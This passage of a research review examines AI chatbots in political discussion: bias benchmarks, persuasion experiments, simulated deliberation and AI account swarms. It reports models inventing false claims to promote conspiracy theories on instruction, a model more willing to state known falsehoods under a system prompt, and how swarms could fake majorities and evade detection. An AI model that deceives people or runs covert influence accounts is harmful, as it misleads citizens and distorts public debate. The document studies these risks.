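A bigger problem is that the benchmark can't detect a bias that the polls and the models share. If the climate policy briefing and a model's training text both leaned left, the briefing and the model would both move people to the left, and the model would look good. Conversely, a chatbot with newer or better information than the poll would look bad. Hewitt and colleagues left out immigration because the relevant facts had changed since the last poll, although it is one of the topics on which people would most like to know whether chatbots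 are biased.

A model can also move people in the same direction as a poll by giving them faulty or one-sided arguments. For these reasons, Kroner Dale and colleagues don't want developers to train models to match the polls. They would treat a correlation of zero or below as a warning to investigate. This seems the right use for the benchmark, as long as nobody takes the absence of a warning as proof that a model is fair. They also plan to test new models on simulated users and run an experiment with people only when the results look unusual. That would be much cheaper, but they first need to show that simulated users change their minds as people do.

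### Measuring slant in what a model writes

Most tests of political bias examine only a model's text. The simplest give the model a questionnaire, such as the Political Compass Test, which places people on a left-right scale and a libertarian-authoritarian one. Chatterjee (2026), in *Navigating the digital spectrum*, gave this test to eight open models in 14 languages, varying the instructions, the answer format and the order of the options. Most models leaned towards the libertarian left on average, but their positions shifted considerably with the language, the wording of the instructions and the answer format, so a single score from one version of the questionnaire is weak evidence of a model's political leaning.

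Another method compares a model's wording with that of politicians. *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse* (2026) scores Reddit comments from −1 (liberal) to 1 (conservative) by comparing their words and phrases with those in US Congress speeches. The method works on ordinary text, but its scores correlate only modestly with seven other measures. One likely reason is that each party has favourite topics, so a comment can score as liberal just because it is about a subject Democrats often bring up.

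The developers' own tests are closer to how people use chatbots. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a test with 1,350 pairs of prompts. The prompts in each pair ask for the same kind of help from opposite political perspectives. One might ask for an essay in favour of the Democrats' healthcare policy, and the other for one in favour of the Republicans'. Another model then judges whether the two replies are similar in depth, engagement and strength of evidence.

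| Model | Pairs judged even-handed |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% |
| Grok 4 | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% |
| GPT-5 | 89% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% |

Newer Claude models scored 95% and 96% in April 2026, according to *Anthropic Publishes Election Safeguard Benchmarks Ahead of US Midterms*.

Anthropic designed this test and used Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the judge, which is a conflict of interest, although two competitors scored higher than Claude. When GPT-5 judged the same replies, its verdicts matched Claude's on 92% of them, while human judges agreed with each other on 85%. The comparison also wasn't quite fair, because Claude had a system prompt (instructions a model receives before every conversation) that asked it to be even-handed, while GPT-5 and Gemini had none. Anthropic acknowledges that such differences could affect the results.

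The two judges disagreed most about Llama 4. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* explains that GPT-5 sometimes accepted a pair in which one reply was helpful and neutral but didn't do what the prompt asked. Whether that counts as bias depends on whether fairness means helping both sides equally or staying neutral. The criteria also omit accuracy, so a model could write equally detailed essays for both sides but make more false claims for one, as in the election experiments.

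For *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025), OpenAI wrote roughly 500 questions on 100 topics, with five versions per topic ranging from an emotionally charged liberal question to an equally charged conservative one. A language model scored the replies for five faults, such as presenting political opinions as its own, covering one side more fully or amplifying the user's anger. GPT-5's bias score was about 30% lower than those of earlier OpenAI models. All the models were close to objective on neutral questions and did worse on charged ones, especially the liberal ones.

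OpenAI also estimates that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's replies show any political bias. Most replies have nothing to do with politics, however, so the rate among political replies could be much higher. If one reply in 100 were political, 0.01% of all replies would be 1% of the political ones.

Developers have a strong interest in good scores. Anthropic published its results as the Trump administration was stepping up its campaign against "woke AI" (Fortune, 2025). A July 2025 executive order covers ideological bias in AI systems that the US government buys. Tests by outsiders are therefore especially useful, and some find biases that a comparison of US parties would miss. *Poli-Bias* (2026) gave models legally equivalent scenarios involving different countries. Two of Alibaba's Qwen3.5 models rejected the premise for one country but not the other in 22.3% and 14.2% of pairs, compared with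 at most 2.8% for the other models.

### How slant gets into an agent

A model can pick up a slant from the text it learns from or from later training, though developers also use later training to reduce slant. Anthropic, for instance, rewards replies that don't reveal whether Claude is liberal or conservative. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) tests a different method, in which each training example has a label describing its editorial perspective. Prompting the finished model with an "UNBIASED" label is meant to produce more even-handed answers.

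The operator's prompt can easily override this training. Companies that build products on Claude don't have to follow Anthropic's standards for even-handedness and can set Claude up to reflect their own values. A model's good score is therefore weak evidence of how a campaign's chatbot built on it will behave.

The material an agent draws on, such as a compiled list of arguments or retrieved documents, can also make it unfair. *Polistemics* (2026) tested models as sources of information about German parties. With good information, they scored between 94% and 99% for every party. Without it, a Qwen model scored 28 points lower for Die Linke, a left-wing party, than for the other parties. The gaps came mainly from models misreporting what they had been given or failing to convey uncertainty, and hardly at all from open partiality. An agent in a citizen consultation could treat a small party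 or group unfairly just because less has been written about it.

Organisers should therefore test the whole agent, with its prompt and documents, and include questions that the documents don't answer.

### What happens when people expect bias

Warning users about a model's bias could be a simpler protection than removing it. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) tested warnings on 2,144 Americans who each held a view that most academic economists reject, such as that rent control improves the supply of affordable housing. GPT-4.1, instructed not to invent evidence, tried to change their minds in three rounds of conversation.

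A quarter of the participants saw no warning before the conversation. Another quarter read that AI systems may be biased despite efforts to prevent it. The rest read that ChatGPT had learned from text that favoured the party they opposed, and half of this group also saw information and a photograph linking OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to that party.

Without a warning, agreement with the misconception fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. With the strongest warning it fell by 0.86, which is 28% less (95% CI 16–40%). The version without Altman reduced persuasion by 23%. Without a warning, 34.4% of people completely reversed their view, compared with 22.1% with the strongest one. The general warning made almost no difference, so the standard disclaimer under many chatbots probably does little to make people more critical.

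People who saw the strongest warning wrote more and argued back more without becoming more dismissive, which is encouraging for anyone who wants people to examine an agent's arguments. But the chatbot was defending the consensus among economists, so if the economists are right, the extra resistance mostly kept people from correcting their mistakes. A useful warning would have to help people more when the chatbot is wrong, and the experiment doesn't show whether warnings do this.

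Warnings like these would be easy to misuse. Republicans read that Altman had donated to Democrats and once compared Donald Trump to Hitler, while Democrats read that he had given $1 million to Trump's inaugural fund. Both accounts were true, yet they made the same chatbot look biased in opposite directions. A politician could use a few selected facts to weaken a fair agent's influence, but the same tactic would leave a biased agent with most of its influence.

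### Arguing for and against conspiracy theories

Since people can't reliably detect bias or errors, it matters whether true claims have a natural advantage over false ones. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested this in four experiments with 3,996 Americans, reported in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated how likely it was to be true, from 0 to 100. The researchers then randomly assigned them to a chatbot that argued either for or against the theory. A fact-checking model classified 91% of the theories in the first three experiments as false.

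In the first experiment, the researchers used a version of GPT-4o without its safeguards and allowed it to invent evidence. Belief in the conspiracy theory rose by 13.6 points when the model argued for it and fell by 12.1 when the model argued against it, so on average the model was not clearly more persuasive when it argued for the truth. But very large changes were more common among people who heard the case against their theory. Belief changed by at least 40 points in 16% of them, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it.

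The standard GPT-4o promoted conspiracy theories just as readily, so its safeguards made no practical difference. In the third experiment, the researchers told it to use only accurate and truthful arguments. The fourth experiment tested newer models and again allowed them to invent evidence.

| Chatbot told to argue for the theory | Conversations in which it tried | Change in belief (points) | False claims |
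|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without safeguards | 97% | +13.6 | 26.5% |
| Standard GPT-4o | 97% | +11.9 | 22.8% |
| Standard GPT-4o, told to be accurate | 85% | +4.6 | 5.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | +23.2 | 40.7% |
| Grok 4 | 94% | +20.9 | 82.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88% | +16.1 | 88.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 21% | −14.0 | 3.6% |

The accuracy instruction reduced the rise in belief by about 60%, while the chatbot remained about as good at arguing against the theories. In 15% of conversations, the model did not argue for the theory, often because the accurate facts led it to argue the opposite, and belief fell by 14.4 points. In the others, its arguments were weaker and had 64% of their usual effect. Slightly more than half of the total reduction therefore seems to have come from weaker arguments, and the rest from the conversations in which the model did not argue for the theory. The researchers did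 not preregister this experiment separately, but the effect is large and the design was otherwise the same as in the second experiment.

GPT-5.2 behaved like this without being told to. It argued against the conspiracy theory in 62.5% of conversations and refused outright in only 15.6%. It still tried to promote the theory in about a fifth, so the abstract slightly overstates the result when it describes the model as almost entirely refusing to do so. For someone who half believes a theory, a good counter-argument is probably more useful than a refusal.

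### Corrections, and what people would share

After the conversation, people who had heard the case for a theory learned that the chatbot might have lied to them. They then talked to a second chatbot, which was given the first conversation and rebutted its false claims. In the first experiment, belief fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below its level before the first conversation. Belief also fell with the standard GPT-4o, ending 3.2 points below its starting level.

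This shows that people had not become attached to their new beliefs, but the conditions for correcting them were unusually favourable. The correction came immediately, addressed exactly what each person had heard and followed an admission of deception. Someone who talks to a dishonest chatbot outside a study will rarely get any of this. A useful follow-up would test how well a correction works a month later, when people may remember the conclusion but not where it came from.

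People also seem to be more careful about what they say in public. In the fourth experiment, they wrote a social media post about the theory before and after the conversation, and said how likely they would be to share it. The share of people who would post in favour of the theory fell by 23.9 percentage points after the chatbot argued against it. When the chatbot argued for the theory, that share rose by less than 9 points with every model, and none of the increases was statistically significant. Nobody posted anything, but the result suggests that a chatbot's false claims may spread less widely than its effect on private beliefs would imply.

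Participants' impressions of the chatbot were a poor guide to its honesty. In the first two experiments, they rated the chatbot that promoted conspiracy theories as more informative, less adversarial and no more biased than the one that argued against the theories. An analysis of all four experiments, which excluded conversations where the model did not follow its instructions, gave a slight advantage to the chatbot that argued against the theories. People who trusted AI more were easier to persuade in either direction, while political views made no clear difference.

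### Safeguards for an agent in political discussion

An instruction to be accurate is easy to add and should be standard in any agent that argues. But it will do much less to prevent one-sidedness on most political questions than it did on conspiracy theories. A model that has to be accurate soon runs short of arguments for a false theory, because few true facts support it, while each side of a debate about taxes has plenty of true facts to use. Even on conspiracy theories, the most accurate quarter of conversations in the first two experiments raised belief by about 11 points, because the chatbot could select suggestive facts and leave out their context. Costello and colleagues call this *paltering*, and fact-checkers can't catch it by checking claims one at a time. An agent in a public discussion therefore also needs an instruction to give the best evidence against its own position, or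 a second agent that does so.

None of this restrains an operator who wants to deceive people, because the operator writes the prompt. Only the model's developer can make it resist instructions to deceive, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.2. Anthropic says it has trained its models to refuse to generate rhetoric that could "unduly alter people's political views", yet Claude Opus 4.6 argued for conspiracy theories in 97% of conversations when told to.

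This kind of resistance can also weaken from one model to the next. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of the same model, reports that Mythos 5.1 was more willing than recent Claude models to assert claims it knew to be false when a system prompt instructed it to and it judged the harm to be low. Organisers should therefore retest an agent whenever its underlying model changes. They should also keep the conversations and a way to contact participants, so that they can identify any false claims the agent made and send corrections to the people who received them.

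## Language models in place of human participants

Even an accurate and fair agent can reduce people's part in political discussion. Organisers can have models deliberate instead of citizens, as Habermolt does with its AI representatives. People may also argue or post less when they think a machine is present. One operator can also run thousands of accounts to make its view seem widely shared.

### Measuring whether a group reasons together

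In *The Deliberative Deficit*, Maurice Flechtner asks whether LLMs can deliberate among themselves. Flechtner uses the Deliberative Reason Index (DRI), which political scientists developed for citizens' assemblies. The Discourse Quality Index can't answer the question because it scores how participants talk, and LLMs are good at sounding reasonable.

Before and after a discussion, each participant rates 20 to 40 statements about the issue, called considerations, and ranks a smaller set of policies. The index then takes every pair of participants, *i* and *j*, and compares how similarly they rated the considerations (C) with how similarly they ranked the policies (P):

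DRI = 1 − (2/n) Σ |ρ(Cᵢ, Cⱼ) − ρ(Pᵢ, Pⱼ)|

Here n is the number of pairs, and ρ is Spearman's rank correlation, which runs from −1 (opposite orders) to 1 (the same order). If two people's ratings correlate at 0.6 and their rankings at 0.5, the gap is 0.1 and the pair scores 0.8. If the ratings correlate at 0.6 but the rankings at −0.4, the gap is 1 and the pair scores −1, because the two people seem to share reasons but draw very different conclusions from them.

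Two people who disagree about the considerations as much as about the policies score a perfect 1 on the index. Scores are higher when people share an understanding of how reasons bear on the choice, which researchers call *meta-consensus*, even if they disagree about what to do. The index doesn't measure whether the considerations are true, so a group that reasons consistently from a false belief can also score 1.

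### Models deliberating with each other

Flechtner draws on 1,980 simulated discussions of topics from 12 real citizens' assemblies. In each, five LLM agents answered a survey, spoke in two rounds and answered the survey again. The models were late-2025 versions of GPT, Gemini, Claude, DeepSeek and Kimi. In a third of the runs, the agents skipped the discussion, to show how much their answers changed without one. The table gives results for agents whose prompt explained what good deliberation requires, except for the discourse score, which also includes agents with a shorter prompt.

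| Measure | People | LLM agents |
|---|---|---|
| Discourse quality, scored automatically (0–4) | 2.98 | 2.94 |
| Gain in DRI | 0.099 | 0.029 |
| Average distance between participants' views beforehand | 18.8 | 6.5 |
| Change in that distance | −1.21 | +0.26 |

The agents talked roughly as well as people did, but their DRI rose by less than a third as much. Their gain of 0.029 means the average gap between the two correlations shrank by only about 0.015. The largest gain, about 0.24, was on a question about a bridge in Fremantle, Australia. The index fell on some ethically contested topics, including Swiss healthcare reform and begging in Uppsala, Sweden. Flechtner concludes that LLMs do best where it is fairly clear which policy a consideration supports, and worst where people disagree about this. This is plausible, but the results for single topics are too uncertain to establish it.

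The overall gain is also uncertain. One statistical test found it significant, but its 95% confidence interval runs from −0.004 to 0.076, which includes zero. The interval for people is also wide, at 0.026 to 0.196. The two results are not fully comparable, because the human figure is a plain before-and-after change and citizens' assemblies usually give people days of discussion, briefing materials and access to experts.

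The experiment's design also explains some of the agents' similarity. Most groups consisted of five copies of one model with the same instructions, set to always pick the most probable word, so their answers could hardly have differed much at the start. Groups that mixed models from different companies started at about 9.5, still half the human figure. Agents that start with nearly the same answers may also start with a high DRI, which would leave little room for improvement.

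A small pilot addressed this by giving each agent different values, based on the survey answers of real assembly members. The agents then started further apart than people do (27.7), yet their DRI did not rise. They came to agree more about the considerations but not about the policies, whereas people converged more on the policies. Flechtner suspects that the agents adjusted their reasons to fit their conclusions. However, the prompt also told each agent to adopt its viewpoint "consistently" in the survey and the discussion, which may have discouraged the agents from changing their minds.

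### Simulated citizens

Models could still be useful substitutes if they predicted what a real public would conclude. Jang, Min and colleagues (2026) tested this in *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* with newer models, including OpenAI's GPT-6-sol. They gave the models profiles of 640 fictional Koreans, balanced by sex, age, education and region, and asked each simulated citizen to choose between two positions on each of eight policy questions from national surveys.

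GPT-6-sol's answers differed from those of real demographic groups by an average of 29 percentage points. On one question about work and family, nearly every simulated citizen chose the position that 61% of real respondents favoured. In 110 comparisons where the survey showed one group favouring a position more than another, the simulated groups differed in the same direction 49 times and in the opposite direction 51 times. The other models did no better overall. Adding a detailed life story to a profile's basic demographics didn't help, and neither did letting the model vary its answers at random.

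Jang and colleagues then put the agents in rooms of six, with three on each side, for three rounds of debate. Between 35% and 50% of GPT-6-sol's agents changed position. When the researchers repeated the exercise but let each agent see only its own earlier messages, the rooms' final positions were nearly the same with five of the six models, so most of the movement didn't depend on what other agents said. Rooms where nobody changed sides scored at least as well on justification, respect and responsiveness as rooms where many did, so these scores are weak evidence of whether the agents influenced each other.

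A one-line reminder of an agent's starting position sharply reduced later changes. Flechtner's agents saw their previous answers when they retook the survey, which may similarly have kept their DRI gains small.

In their last test, Jang and colleagues built agents from the records of 498 real respondents to a 2017 South Korean deliberative poll on two nuclear reactors. The agents did not reproduce the panel's initial opinions or how those opinions changed. An organiser who used such a simulation to predict what citizens would support could easily be wrong.

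Jang and colleagues suggest using simulated debates to find arguments instead. Over the three rounds, their agents nearly doubled the number of distinct reasons they gave, and most gave reasons for both sides. Such debates would be an inexpensive way to draft a briefing for a real assembly, or a list of arguments for a system like ArgumentBot, as long as nobody treats the number of agents on each side as evidence of public opinion.

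### Arguing back less

A language model can also replace just one of the people in a conversation. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which participants and an LLM discussed a matter of opinion, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. The LLM tried to move all participants towards the opposite of their initial view. Some participants believed they were talking to another person and others to an AI.

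Participants who thought they were talking to an AI were more persuaded. They also disagreed less openly, used words like "but" and "however" less often, and gave fewer reasons for their own position. The same system wrote all the replies, so the difference must have come from what people believed about their partner.

Tomaino attributes this to people's assumption that an AI can't change its mind. In pilot studies, many said that an AI has no real opinions or that its position is effectively hard-coded, which makes arguing with it seem pointless. Arguing makes people harder to persuade because they have to think of reasons for what they already believe, so people who don't argue are more open to the other side.

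Further experiments support this explanation. Participants argued more, and the AI's advantage shrank, when the researchers told them that the AI could be persuaded or gave them the goal of persuading their partner. The AI also lost its advantage when participants received a message that they couldn't answer.

The effect may be weaker in politics. People who feel strongly about immigration might argue with anyone, and in the experiment with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, claiming to be human did not change how persuasive the chatbot was. Beliefs about an AI can also make people argue back more, as they did after reading that ChatGPT was biased against their party.

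If the effect carries over, it complicates the case for disclosure. A label stops a bot from posing as a person, but it may also lead people to keep their objections to themselves, and other readers of a public thread would then miss those objections. Developers could tell users that an agent is open to persuasion, but this would be honest only if the agent did revise its position in response to good arguments.

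Flechtner has almost the opposite worry, that people who argue with an LLM treat it as a partner that can weigh their reasons when it may not be able to. If Flechtner is right, it makes sense not to bother arguing with an LLM. But it would also make sense to give its opinions less weight, and Tomaino's participants gave them more.

### Do people post less when bots take part?

There is little direct evidence that bots drive people out of discussions. In the closest test, *AI-human hybrid conversations*, Chakraborty, You and Banerjee (2026) had 221 US students discuss Thanksgiving memories in nine online threads over four days in November 2026. Three threads had no AI, three had "generic" AI agents that mostly asked questions, and three had "persona" agents that talked about themselves. The agents had the same kind of display names as the students.

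| Result | No AI | Generic AI | Persona AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comments per student | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.2 |
| Replies to other students, per student | 0.48 | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| Students who posted but got no reply | 63% | 27% | 21% |
| Students who posted a second time | 56% | 55% | 58% |
| Felt heard (1–7) | 4.5 | 5.1 | 4.5 |
| Willing to join another discussion (1–7) | 4.0 | 4.1 | 3.6 |
| Suspected an AI in their thread | 61% | 66% | 64% |

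The students posted about as much with AI agents as without them. Those in the generic AI threads replied to each other less, but the difference was only about nine replies in total and could easily be due to chance. Far fewer students went unanswered in the threads with AI. Students who got a reply within five minutes usually posted again, and Chakraborty and colleagues conclude from this that quick replies keep people in a discussion. But about the same share of students posted a second time in all three conditions, so it isn't clear that the agents kept anyone who would otherwise have left.

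The students' own posts also covered more varied subjects in the threads with AI. That is encouraging, but each condition had only three threads, so one unusual thread could shift the average a lot.

This experiment can't show whether people withdraw when they suspect that bots are present, because the consent form told everyone that AI agents might take part. Students in the human-only threads were almost as likely to suspect an AI as those whose threads included one. Students also had to post at least once to earn extra course credit, and describing a family dinner carries little social risk. A better test would use a political topic, tell only some groups about the AI and let people leave whenever they liked.

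Other evidence points to a loss of trust, but most of it concerns what people expect to happen. Participants in *PeerPen* (2026), a study of AI writing help for online mental health support, thought such tools would make readers doubt every comment, including those people had written alone. One imagined wondering, "Am I talking to a person, or just a bot?" Jungherr and Rauchfleisch asked people about avoiding political conversations, including whether people would engage less with political content if campaigns commonly used the kind of outreach described. The average UK avoidance score was 3.84 out of 7, close to the middle of the scale. In the second ArgumentBot experiment, people who had actually talked alongside a bot felt that participants had less opportunity to contribute.

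There may also be a trade-off between how many people take part in a conversation and how good it is. *The Impact of Generative AI on Social Media* (2025) reports an experiment with tools such as an AI chat assistant and suggested replies. The tools broadened participation and increased the volume of content, but the researchers warn that such tools can lower the quality of what people write later in the same thread.

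### Many accounts with one operator

People can keep posting and still lose their influence if fake accounts outnumber them. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025), in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, describe how AI could make it much easier to outnumber people with fake accounts. They define a *swarm* as a set of AI agents that keep stable identities and memories, pursue a shared goal while varying what they write, and adapt to people's reactions. A swarm needs little human supervision and can work on several platforms at once. Older botnets mostly repeated the same messages, which made them easier to detect.

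A swarm of AI agents could join many communities, present the same position in each community's own style, and "like" the posts that support it. People often judge an opinion partly by how many others seem to hold it. If apparently unrelated people in very different groups all agree, the position looks like common sense, and some real users will adopt and repeat it.

A few fake accounts may be enough to change which side appears to have the majority, because most people who read a discussion never post. Suppose 1,000 people read a thread and ten of them comment, six against a proposal and four in favour. Three fake supporters would make the count seven to six in favour.

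Schroeder and colleagues also point out that a crowd's judgement is valuable only if its members judge independently. If 100 people each estimate what a policy will cost and their errors are unrelated, the average is typically about ten times as accurate as a single estimate. A hundred accounts run by one operator add only that operator's estimate, however different their messages look.

The damage could continue after people find out. Users may retreat to private groups or stop posting, and others may dismiss real people as bots. Students were suspicious even in the human-only threads, which suggests how easily that could happen. Platforms and readers might then rely more on verified accounts and famous names, leaving ordinary people with less influence. Schroeder and colleagues note that some operators may welcome exposure because distrust was part of their aim.

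So far, the evidence they cite is of forerunners to agents that join political discussions. They mention deepfakes in the 2024 campaigns in Taiwan, India, Indonesia and the US, but deepfakes don't hold conversations. They also describe the pro-Kremlin "Pravda" network, which copies articles across hundreds of websites that few people visit, apparently so that LLMs will learn from them and influence the people who use chatbots. This doesn't involve agents joining a discussion either.

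The Russian Internet Research Agency's 2016 operation on Twitter, which predated generative AI, is a reason for caution about the effects of AI swarms. Researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout, and 1% of users saw 70% of the content. AI swarms might have more effect by adapting to each community, but they would still have to reach people who don't already agree. The Zurich accounts on r/changemyview showed that bots can go unnoticed in a forum for months, but they weren't a swarm, because people checked every comment and the accounts had no common position to promote.

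Campaigns that combine AI with people may be a more likely threat than fully automatic swarms. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026), which examines the risks in Africa, expects such campaigns because effective operations still depend on local networks. They would also be harder to catch with tools that look only for automated behaviour. Schroeder and colleagues recommend watching for accounts that act together in suspicious ways, and letting people prove that they are human without giving up their anonymity. Neither measure requires anyone to decide which opinions are true, but the first could flag real grassroots campaigns, which also produce sudden bursts of similar posts.

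### The value of taking part

If a future simulation could predict exactly what a citizens' assembly would recommend, a government might see no reason to hold the assembly. The government would be right if discussion matters only because it produces good decisions.

People who have to live with a decision have a claim to a say in it. Under Habermas's standard, a discussion must be open to anyone competent to join, and correctly predicting that someone would accept a policy doesn't count as their accepting it. People who take part can reject the question, complain that others have misunderstood them or raise something nobody had thought to ask, while a simulated citizen can't even object that its profile is wrong. John Stuart Mill argued that taking part also teaches people how public decisions work and what their neighbours want, which they can't learn from a discussion among machines.

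An organiser who simulates the public chooses the model, writes the profiles and runs the discussion, and there are no human participants to disagree with those choices. Most people never join a consultation, and representatives already make most political decisions for them, but voters can remove an elected representative. Members of a citizens' assembly are real citizens who may surprise the organisers.

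The best defence of agents is that existing discussions already leave many people out. Schroeder and colleagues accept that openly labelled tools could help people who lack time or don't speak the main language well. In the Afghan experiments, the agent helped women in women-only groups contribute more ideas. In such cases agents help people join in and speak for themselves, so the argument for participation supports using them.

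Using an agent to bring in only the views of absent people is harder to defend. When Chakraborty and colleagues increased the share of female personas in simulated technology discussions based on Reddit threads, the conversation shifted towards usability, caregiving and unnoticed maintenance work, but did not become broader overall. These subjects may deserve more attention. However, the study relied on a program that guessed each Reddit user's gender from their writing, and the Korean simulations got the direction of group differences wrong about as often as right. The personas could therefore reflect patterns in a model rather than what women care about.

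Chakraborty and colleagues propose putting such agents into discussions with real people to see whether the agents change what people talk about. It would be just as important to measure whether members of the group an agent represents speak more, because they feel welcome, or less, because the agent has already spoken for them.
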